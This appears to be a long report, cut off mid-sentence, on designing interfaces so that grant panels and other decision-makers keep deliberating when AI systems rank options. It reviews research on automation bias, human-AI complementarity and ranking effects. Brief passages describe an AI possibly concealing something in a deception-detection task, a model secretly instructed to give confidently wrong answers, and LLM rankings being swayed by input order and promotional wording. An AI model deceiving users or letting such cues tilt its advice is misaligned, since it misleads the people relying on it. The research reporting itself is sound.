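# Designing decision interfaces that keep people deciding when machines rank the options

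## How a decision interface shapes a choice

A decision interface is what people use to see and act on a machine's output when they make a choice. It includes the screen, the order of the steps, and the rules for accepting or changing the output. Radiologists use one when software marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and hiring managers use one when a program gives them a shortlist. Some machines only gather options. Others score and rank them, and many also make a recommendation, which names one option or answer as the best. A person usually still signs off at the end, but whether they have also decided anything depends a good deal on how the interface presents the machine's output.

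The design problem is to keep the machine's speed, and often its accuracy, while the people responsible for the choice continue to deliberate. Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against several options before choosing, alone or with others. Checking a single proposal for obvious mistakes is useful, but that is inspection, and someone can do it well without ever reading a better option.

### Forty applications, three grants

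For example, a small foundation might have a five-member panel, 40 applications and money for three grants. An AI scores and ranks the applications before the panel meets to choose. One applicant is a town library that wants to run evening classes. Before the panel votes, the library's application goes through several steps, and something is decided at each one.

The foundation's software first searches a register of local organisations and invites those whose descriptions match the call. A group that describes itself in unusual words never hears about the money. The library hears about it, and 46 organisations apply. A filter then drops six applications as incomplete or ineligible, which leaves the 40. Somebody wrote the eligibility rule, perhaps months ago, and the panel has to follow it without voting on it.

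The score comes next. Suppose the AI marks each application out of 100 for community need and for track record, then averages the two. The library gets 90 for need and 50 for track record, so it scores 70. An established charity with 72 and 76 scores 74 and ranks above it. If need counted for 70% of the score, the library would have 78 and the charity 73.2, so the library would rank higher. The projects are the same in both cases, so their order depends on the weights, which are a judgement about what the foundation is for.

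A ranking omits the distances between scores. Third place might have 74.1 points and fourth place 73.9, a gap that could easily be noise, but if there is only enough money to fund the top three, the list makes third place look like a winner and fourth place look like a loser.

The display can also shrink the option set (the options actually shown to the people deciding). If the first page shows ten of 40 applications and nobody clicks further, the option set falls from 40 to ten. There are 9,880 ways to pick three applications from 40 but only 120 ways to pick three from ten, so the page length has removed almost 99% of the possible outcomes.

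The last step is approval. One click accepts the machine's top three. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, requires a written reason and the chair's signature. This takes a quarter of an hour, in front of colleagues who want to go home.

None of this requires bad intent, and some of it is hard to avoid. At half an hour per application, each member would need 20 hours to read all 40, so the panel needs help. It can choose which of these steps to leave to the machine and which to keep open to its members' judgment.

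### Levels of automation

Engineers have had terms for this since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and became known for its scale of ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the general form that most later work uses. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the grant panel.

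| Level | What the machine does | With the 40 applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Members read everything themselves |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Members see all 40, with summaries |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Members see ten |
| 4 | Suggests one | Members see a proposed set of three |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Award letters go out after the panel clicks "approve" |
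| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | Letters go out on Friday unless the panel objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs people | The panel gets a report afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The panel can request a report |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if its program calls for it | The panel may never hear |
| 10 | Acts alone | There is no panel |

Two of the steps on this ladder are bigger than they look. The first is the step to level 3, because from there upward people cannot choose options the machine has left out. The second is the step from level 5, where no awards are made until the panel acts, to level 6, where they are made if the panel does nothing.

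Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: taking in information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A grant system can automate the analysis almost completely and leave the selection to people, but a ranked list makes the two harder to separate. A list that shows all 40 applications is formally at level 2. When there is money for exactly three grants, however, people read the top three as a suggestion, which is level 4, whether or not the designers intended it.

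The same paper warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described one such change, in jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A panel with an "approve" button has a similar job. The levels don't measure how well the panel does it, since a panel can be at level 4 whether it argues over the proposed three for an afternoon or clicks "approve" within a minute.

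### Four working conditions of human agency

Telling those two panels apart requires an account of what it is to decide for oneself, which philosophers discuss as autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies their discussion to professionals who use AI advice. It defines autonomy as the ability to make decisions and act on values that are significantly one's own. This definition has two conditions. Competence is having the skills that good judgement in a field requires, and authenticity means that the values behind the judgement are really the person's own.

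Those conditions are hard to check on a screen, so this report goes beyond the two that Buijsman and colleagues give and translates them into four more practical ones for design. People have agency in a decision when they can form their own view, change the options and the criteria, refuse the machine's proposal without penalty, and affect the outcome by doing so.

The evidence suggests that it isn't easy to form a view of one's own. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most AI systems give no sign when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during an MRI scan and knows to distrust the image, but a panel member looking at a score of 70 has no comparable cue. People can also be influenced without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about social media with an AI assistant that leaned for or against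 it. The posts drifted toward the assistant's side, and so did the opinions that the writers gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it ran against it. So a panel member's sincere report that a view is her own is weak evidence that the AI didn't influence it. She needs to examine at least some of the application directly, rather than through the AI's score or summary.

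Being able to change the options and criteria matters because a fair choice among unfairly selected options is still a poor choice. *Autonomy by Design* describes a case in which a hiring manager who is committed to treating all candidates fairly uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she can assess the remaining candidates scrupulously and still break her commitment without having had a chance to notice. The grant panel is in the same position unless it can look at the six discarded applications and change the relative weights of need and track record.

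Penalties for refusing a recommendation may come from outside the software. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It counts painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so a doctor can have very good reasons to depart from its advice. Doctors can still prescribe more than the system advises, but those who do are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted. The written reason and the chair's signature in the grant example are very mild penalties of the same kind.

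The last condition, affecting the outcome, rules out panels whose objections are recorded but can't change the grants. A panel can meet this condition without overriding the AI often. If it reads the applications, argues, and then funds exactly the AI's top three, it may still have complete agency, as long as a different judgement would have led to different grants. Agreement alone can't show whether that is true, so finding out takes deliberate tests.

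Buijsman and colleagues accept much of the reasonable objection that people often give up this kind of control and are better for it. They see little harm in a programmer losing some ability to write code unaided if the programmer and assistant together produce better code than before, and few people miss doing mental arithmetic. They are more worried about losing control over decisions and values, partly because AI systems are far less reliable than calculators and their serious errors are harder to spot.

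### What happens when the machine is wrong

People misuse advice in several ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. An example is the panel member who sees the library in eleventh place and never opens its application. Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first value or answer. It can affect even a member who reads every page. She would have given the library 85 on her own, but she gives it 75 because she saw the AI's score of 70 first.

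Overreliance is accepting machine advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting machine advice that is right, as when a panel spots one silly error in a ranking and throws out the whole list. A general warning to distrust the AI will tend to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so whether it helps depends on which problem the panel has. Grant decisions have no answer key, so "wrong" has to mean something like a ranking that the members would reject if they had read the applications carefully.

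Radiology does have correct answers to check decisions against, and an early demonstration comes from that field. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

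Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced, so even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same people would have done with no suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore treats the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but doesn't assume the effect would be as large in routine screening, which seems right.

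Whether the advice comes from a machine may not be the most important factor here. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. Advice can still help overall, even if people sometimes follow it when it is wrong. In a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

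### Cognitive surrender

Newer work studies chatbots, which people consult when they like and which answer in fluent prose. In the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking.

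Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on the others.

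In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the AI chat and got 45.8% of the questions right. The 238 people with access to it scored 71.0% on questions where the AI was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than the group without AI (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose.

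The figure of 79.8% may include people who thought for themselves. The faulty AI gave the same wrong answer that many people reach on their own, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Someone who thought hard, made a mistake and then found that the AI agreed still counts as having surrendered, because the experiment recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence that a faulty assistant does harm, since merely having one available lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

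A good assistant, however, raised people's accuracy by about 25 points, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". If people always behaved as they did in this experiment, an assistant that was right in a share *p* of cases would give an average accuracy of roughly 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*), which passes the unaided 45.8 once *p* exceeds about 0.36. On these puzzles, even an assistant that was wrong 60% of the time would help on average. The drawback is that people's results come to depend on how often the assistant is right, which they cannot see.

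In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong, but accuracy remained much higher when the AI was right. In the third experiment, participants received payment for correct answers and were told after each question whether they had got it right. Among those who opened the chat, rejection of wrong AI answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Accuracy on the questions with a faulty AI rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but the participants who received payment and feedback still did better without AI, getting 64.2% right.

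A grant panel works under worse conditions than that, because nobody tells its members after each vote whether they chose well. Results from the funded projects arrive years later, and if the panel turned down the library's evening classes, it never learns how they would have gone.

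## Dividing the decision between people and machine

Each award depends on how many people a project will draw and how much the project is worth. The panel has much better grounds for trusting the AI with the first question, because within a year or so it can compare the predicted attendance with the actual attendance at the projects it funded. It may never learn whether it should have funded the library's evening classes. To rely on the AI only for attendance, the panel has to consider the two questions separately.

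### Four parts of a decision

Most choices from a ranked list have four parts: finding the options, predicting facts about them, setting the values that make one result better than another, and choosing. A single score mixes these together. The library's 70 out of 100 contains a forecast of what the library will achieve and also somebody's view of how much each achievement matters. A panel can separate the parts like this:

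1. Write down the questions that the panel must answer before it can make an award.
2. Ask of each question whether facts alone would settle it. If two members could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer, the question is about values and goes to people.
3. For each factual question, compare how people, the machine and the two together have done on past cases. Give the question to whichever did best.
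4. Before giving a question to both, name what each knows or can do that the other can't.
5. Let people and the machine both look for options, and let people add to the machine's list.
6. Have people agree on criteria and weights before they see a ranking, and then make the choice.

| Part | In the grant decision | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding options | Which groups hear about the money, and which applications members read | Both |
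| Predicting facts | How many people will come, and whether the budget will hold | Whoever has the better record, often the machine |
| Setting values | How much need matters compared with track record | Members |
| Choosing | Which three applicants get grants | Members |

If the foundation has attendance figures for 60 finished projects, it can use them to compare the AI's forecasts with its members'. It can give the original applications to the AI and to two members, hide the results and ask for attendance forecasts. The members can then edit the AI's numbers, which gives a third set of forecasts and shows whether their edits help. With 60 cases, the foundation can detect only large differences in accuracy.

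Designers also need a reason to combine a person with a machine. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reviews formal work on complementarity, which occurs when a human-AI team does better than either member alone. It lists possible sources, including different information and different objectives. It also cites a proof by Donahue and colleagues that no combination can beat both members if one does at least as well as the other on every kind of case. For example, if the AI forecasts projects of every size better than people do, adding their forecasts can't improve on the AI's own.

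### The case for leaving people out of the facts

If the AI forecasts attendance better than the members do, letting them adjust its forecasts will probably make the forecasts worse. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why, ethics and law aside, a person should be involved at all when they could do best by always following the AI's advice.

Substantial evidence supports this view. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

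Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the AI was stronger, the combinations fell short by 0.54, and when people were stronger, the combinations beat both by 0.46.

One experiment in the review produced both patterns with the same interface. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a weak forecaster is likely to supervise a strong one poorly.

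People can also perform worse when the machine is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention still costs money, and her presence leads everyone else to think that somebody checked.

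So on purely factual questions, the panel should usually accept a better forecaster's number. If a member knows something missing from the AI's information, such as that the library's heating has failed, she can add it and ask for a new forecast. The forecast then takes account of what she knows, but not her general feeling that libraries are always half empty.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the losses were shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they restricted the review to studies from 2022 and 2023.

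The newer experiments don't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so this doesn't show that the problem has got worse, but it clearly remains.

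There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.35. It rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. Also, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

*AutoAnalysis* also gives some support for dividing the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a sizeable loss. In the newer set, experiments with some division of labour did better than those without, when measured against the stronger of person or AI working alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

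Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to combine human and AI answers question by question. They gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 lay participants. They left one source out of the combination test because the AI got nearly all of its questions right. On the test questions from the other eight, the AI scored 68.9%, while a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. They then used confidence ratings to choose between the human and AI answers to each question, and their best rule scored 69.3%.

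That gain of 0.4 points is far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method for choosing between their answers and the AI's could have added only about nine points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. Experts might have done better than lay participants, but a stronger model would have left them fewer errors to correct.

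In another condition, the model split its hardest questions into subtasks and passed the subtasks it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't rise on questions about deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something, the model wrote subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether that AI was behaving suspiciously. These figures come from only 122 test questions in all, but the failure is easy to understand and is a good reason for people to write the list of questions themselves.

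The strongest challenge to the pessimistic reading is that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical participant got a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. When people had both the AI's explanations and feedback on results, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short of it by 0.31.

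The uncertainty interval around the estimate of 0.30 includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that do. If they are right about feedback, a panel that records its attendance forecasts and checks them a year later could learn when to correct the AI, but it can't check in the same way whether evening classes were worth more than a choir.

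### Where people should choose

All this evidence comes from tasks where answers can be scored. To calculate *g*, a researcher has to know which answer is better, and Vaccaro and colleagues limited their 2024 conclusion to the kinds of performance that the experimenters had measured. The finding that people worsen the results of a better machine doesn't apply to decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to fund a library or a charity, because "better" has no meaning until somebody has chosen what to value.

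An AI might predict a panel's choices from its past awards, perhaps very accurately, but the panel might have changed its mind since then. The prediction would also overlook whatever earlier panels overlooked, including groups that never heard about the money. A panel can still reasonably delegate small, routine awards, where the time saved may outweigh these problems. It should do so openly and review the decision from time to time.

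Values also conflict within a panel. If two members want to reach as many people as possible and three want to help those whom nobody else helps, any ranking favors one side. If the panel decides instead of the ranking, the members who lose can first try to change the others' minds, though the panel may still choose unwisely.

The possibility that conditions will change justifies having people watch the AI's record and suspend its use when the record slips, but not letting them adjust every forecast in the meantime. An AI trained on past projects may forecast badly when a bus route closes or a new kind of project appears, and people may notice this before its record shows it. But *Confirmation bias* also describes a study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI on cases unlike those in its training did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. *The Past and Future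 of AI Scientists* (2026) includes a failure to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case among the ways that collaboration goes wrong.

Finally, someone must answer for the result. The charity that comes fourth may ask why it got nothing, and saying that the model ranked it fourth describes the procedure without giving a reason. A chair who helped set the criteria and compare the applications can give one. This only works if the panel could have chosen differently, because a chair who signs whatever arrives would receive the charity's complaint without being able to explain the result.

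### How people trade control for results

How much control people say they want depends on the subject. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) had participants choose between an algorithm and a human expert to make a decision for them. Each option either gave the participant the final say or did not, and offered either a better or a worse result. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the paper's three samples add up to 631.

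In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing part of their income. Raising the algorithm's expected return from 3% to 21% moved their preferences toward it by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale, while giving them the final say over its decision moved their preferences by only half a point. In the second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest, and having the final say made no reliable difference to their preferences.

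In the third study, another 210 people imagined using a dating service. Raising the accuracy of the algorithm's matches from 75% to 95% added 1.3 points, and giving people the final say added 1.7.

A jump from 3% to 21% is proportionally much bigger than one from 75% to 95%, so the experiments can't show that people care less about results in love than in money. But Schaap and colleagues offered the same kind of control in both, and its effect more than tripled. They also found little sign that people dislike algorithms as such. Participants had no reliable preference for the human over the algorithm in the two investment experiments, and only a slight one in the dating experiment.

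These results fit the division proposed here fairly well. People readily give up control when everyone agrees what a good result is, but keep it when the result is personal and hard to measure. The comparison is limited because the one-pound stake was tiny and the third experiment involved no actual dates. The participants were also deciding about their own lives, whereas a panel that gives up control does so on behalf of its applicants.

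### How weights hide value choices

The library overtook the charity once need was given more weight. Most ranked lists contain value judgments in weights like these, which look like technical settings. The usual method, the weighted sum, multiplies an option's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. Suppose the panel scores projects A and B out of ten on reach, cost and risk, with cheaper and safer projects scoring higher.

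| | Reach | Cost | Risk | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7 and wins by 0.1. Moving 0.1 of the total weight from reach to cost puts B ahead by 0.6. A panel that sees only "1. A, 2. B" cannot know that its own view of how much cost matters would have reversed the order.

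The panel can work out exactly where the order flips. A leads B by three points on reach, trails by four on cost and trails by one on risk, so A's lead is

3 × (weight of reach) − 4 × (weight of cost) − 1 × (weight of risk).

If the weight of risk stays at 0.2, A's lead disappears when the weight of reach drops to about 0.486. No panel knows its values to the second decimal place, so a ranking that depends on the difference between 0.50 and 0.486 should count as a tie. The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores, since the totals are equal if A's reach is scored 8.8 instead of 9.

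Converting facts into scores also involves value choices. Some programs rescale each criterion so that the best option gets ten and the worst gets zero. With the first set of weights, that gives A and B five points each. Suppose a poor third project, C, is added, with 2 for reach, 6 for cost and 5 for risk. C comes last whichever way the program calculates, but its low reach raises B's rescaled score for reach, and B now beats A by 7.9 to 5.0. Because a losing option can change how the others rank, a panel should fix its scales in advance along with its weights.

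To set the weights, each member can privately divide 100 points among the criteria before anyone sees a score. The members then compare their figures and discuss the largest gaps. A member who gives reach 60 points and one who gives it 30 disagree about what the foundation is for, and they may not have known it. Once the members have settled on weights and written them down, they can look at the ranking.

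The panel then checks how easily the ranking changes by running it again with each of the five members' own weights. If A beats B under all five sets, the panel can stop worrying about the weights. If A wins under three and B under two, the members should put the ranking aside and debate A and B directly.

People often discover what they care about only when they see the consequences, which is a fair objection to fixing weights early. A ranking that puts an obviously excellent project last may reveal a criterion that everyone forgot. So the panel should be free to change its weights afterwards if it records the old ones and gives a reason that would also apply to other projects. Without that record, members can adjust the weights until their favourite wins and then describe the result as objective. The complementarity experiments didn't test any of this, and the case for it rests on logic.

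A language model that ranks applications directly doesn't show how much weight it gives each criterion, and asking it is only partly reliable. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) gave 12 models thousands of choices among five invented hotels, varying the features at random to measure how much each one affected the models' recommendations. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30. An eco-certificate added 11.6 points on average, but the effect ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points depending on the model.

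The reasons the models gave matched these measured weights imperfectly, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. The models often mentioned a hotel's brand, which hardly affected their choices, and left out the number of reviews, which affected them more. A panel does better to ask the model for a separate score on each criterion, then weight and add the scores itself in a spreadsheet.

### Who controls the option set

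Members also need some control over which options get into the set, because they can't choose an option they never see, however good the weights are. They need to be able to add options, look at rejected ones and read a sample of those ranked below the cut-off.

Members can make up for failures of the AI's search by adding options. If a member knows of a group that the AI didn't invite, she should be able to invite it, and its application should be scored the same way as the rest. She should also be able to bring any of the 40 applications up for discussion without having to show that the AI was wrong about it.

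People can inspect rejected options quickly when there are few of them. One member could spend three hours reading the six applications that the filter dropped, and the panel might learn that two of them had failed only because the form required a registration number that new groups don't have. Next to the shortlist, the interface should show the filter's rule and how many applications it removed, because otherwise members have no reason to look at the rejected ones.

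The panel needs to sample the applications below the cut-off. Suppose the AI shortlists ten of the 40, and three of the other 30 deserve a place. If the panel reads only the shortlist, it will miss all three. If members also read six of the 30, chosen at random, they have about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the three. If they read 15, the chance is 89%. Split among five members, that is three applications each, or an hour and a half of reading.

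The sample has to be random, because the panel can learn little from the applications just below the line about those at the bottom, where an unusual project may have scored badly for being unusual. When a member finds a good application there, the panel should ask what the AI missed, since the same mistake may have lowered the scores of others that nobody sampled.

### Tilt in model-written lists

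Sometimes a panel asks a language model what to fund before any applications exist, so the model writes the options as well as ranking them. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five recommendations in response to 100 prompts about investments, fields of study, careers and startups. None of the prompts mentioned AI, yet 75.18% of the lists included something related to it, usually in first place.

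AI appeared in nearly every list of startups and fields of study, in 61% of career lists and in 41% of investment lists. Trabelsi and colleagues call this "prominence" rather than bias because there is no agreed figure for how often AI ought to appear. They are right to do so, since a sensible human adviser in 2026 might well include AI in a list of promising startups.

The paper does claim bias in a second test, which compared the models' salary estimates for American jobs with real figures. The models overestimated salaries by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, while the actual salaries of the matched jobs differed by 2.7%. The models could not search and did little or no step-by-step reasoning, so an assistant that can do both might do better.

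For a panel, the tilt matters most when every member starts from the same generated list. A town hall chatbot at the top of the AI's five ideas for local projects isn't evidence that the town needs one. Members can write down their own ideas before they ask the model. They can also ask it for options outside the category it recommends most often, and add those to the list for comparison. Asking several models is a limited safeguard, because every model tested included AI in between 57% and 86% of its lists.

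### Order in the model's input

The order in which a model receives the options can also affect its choice, separately from any effect the displayed order later has on people. In the hotel audit, Baig and colleagues shuffled the five hotels at random. The models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was fifth in the input than when it was first. Baig and colleagues estimated that being first was worth about $12 a night. Order had little effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

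*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found the same tendency in shopping. GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of trials, rising to about 65% when little separated them, and one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first about 97% of the time. The effect is therefore largest when the options are close, as with third place at 74.1 and fourth at 73.9.

Sellers' wording also influenced GPT-4o. A sentence describing a pair of headphones as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price about 13% higher. Grant applicants can write similar sentences, so a panel might have the AI score applications with the self-praise removed.

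The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, or running each comparison with the options in both orders. But the panel has to look at the two results separately, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time on average. As Buecheler and colleagues warn, that average looks exactly like indifference.

The foundation can have the AI rank the 40 applications ten times, shuffling the pile before each run, and record each application's highest and lowest rank. If the library's application moves between third and eleventh place depending on where it was in the pile, the AI's ranking of it is unstable, and a member should read the application.

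## Presenting the options

Now that the panel has settled its options, criteria and weights, someone has to design the screen that shows the AI's output for the 40 applications. The screen can show one proposed set of three, a ranked list, a table of scores or an unordered list, and the format affects what people choose.

### Ranks, scores and bands

Each panel member has 20 hours of reading, so it makes sense to start with the applications the AI scored highest, if the scores are good. The drawback of a ranking is that it affects people even when they already have the scores it is based on.

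In *The Power of Rank Information*, Chun and Larrick (2021) showed that rankings can influence people's choices. They ran seven studies, most of them online experiments, with more than 3,600 participants in all. In one experiment, people chose among six restaurants. One group saw each restaurant's ratings for food, service and overall quality. Another group saw the same ratings plus a ranking from first to sixth. They knew the ranking came only from the overall ratings, so it added nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves. People had a real choice to make, because the top-ranked restaurant didn't have the best food. In the group that saw the ranking, 42% chose the top-ranked restaurant, compared with 30% in the group that didn't.

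The effect persisted when the labels ran from "#3" to "#8", so it doesn't depend on seeing a "#1". Chun and Larrick found a likely reason, which is that participants read more about the top option, so they learned its strengths and missed those of the others. Conlon found a similar effect in an experiment on goods with several attributes. Telling people the value of one attribute, even when they already knew it, made them attend more to it and less to the rest.

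These experiments had no correct choice, so they don't show that people chose worse restaurants. But they suggest how a ranking could mislead a conscientious panel. A member who reads the first application closely and skims the eleventh will have better reasons for funding the first. Those reasons may all be true, and she can defend them in the meeting, but she didn't look as hard for reasons to fund the library.

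People also misjudge what a rank means. Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026), in *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, report eight experiments in which people favoured options from shorter lists. They preferred to hire someone ranked 3rd of 12 over someone ranked 6th of 24, although both were a quarter of the way down. Barnea and colleagues think people mostly count the places between an option and the top. NYU Shanghai's *Beyond Rankings* describes research in which the same rank looked better on a longer list, so people do allow for list length, but apparently not enough. This could matter if the foundation ranked 12 youth projects and 24 arts projects separately and then compared them. The preference for shorter lists weakened when the experimenters pointed out how many options ranked lower, so the screen could show "6th of 24, ahead of 18 others".

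The simplest remedy is to remove the rank numbers and show only the scores. Some application still has to come first, and if all five members get the same alphabetical list, they will all be freshest for the same few applications. Giving each member a different random order keeps the same applicants from benefiting every time, though it won't stop members from favouring what they read first. An unordered list doesn't help members decide what to read first, so it suits ten finalists better than the full set of applications.

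The finalists should also appear side by side. In *Presenting options simultaneously helps people make more optimal decisions* (2017), participants were more likely to pick the best option when they saw all the options together than when they saw them one after another. They seem to have thought about the options more deeply. A table with a row for each application and a column for each criterion allows this comparison.

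Whether the table needs a total score depends on how much the members agree. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) reports a large online experiment in which ratings steered consumers towards the better product when they agreed about quality. When their tastes differed, the ratings didn't help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. The panel's members may well agree about which budgets are sound but disagree about how much need matters. A single total would then not reflect any particular member's priorities, so each member could instead see totals that use her own weights.

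As a compromise, the screen might group applications into "strong", "possible" and "weak" bands without ordering them inside each band, so that people don't treat small differences in score as meaningful. But similar scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If "strong" begins at 74, applications scoring 73.9 and 74.1 land in different bands, and the display exaggerates the gap between them even more than a ranking would.

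Band edges work better where the scores have real gaps. Suppose the best six scores are 81, 80, 74.1, 73.9, 73.5 and 68. An edge between 73.5 and 68 leaves five strong applications for three grants, so the panel has ten possible sets of three to argue about. If the scores have no clear gap, the screen can leave out the bands and show each score with its range of error.

### One alternative or several

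A single recommendation is quick to read and easy to check, but it encourages people to inspect more than to deliberate. Offering a second option seems an obvious improvement, though for a long time prominent evidence indicated that it could backfire.

In a 1995 study, Redelmeier and Shafir asked physicians whether they would only refer a patient with a painful hip to a surgeon or also try another drug. When one drug was available, 47% chose to try it, but when two were available, only 28% chose either. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that having to pick between the drugs made the decision harder, so physicians fell back on the existing plan of referral alone.

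*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a randomised trial of 402 American physicians. The trial used an updated version of the hip case and added a second, in which a patient with back pain asked for three more days of the opioid oxycodone. When the physician started the order, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half the physicians saw one such alternative in each case. The other half saw two in the hip case and two, three or four in the opioid case.

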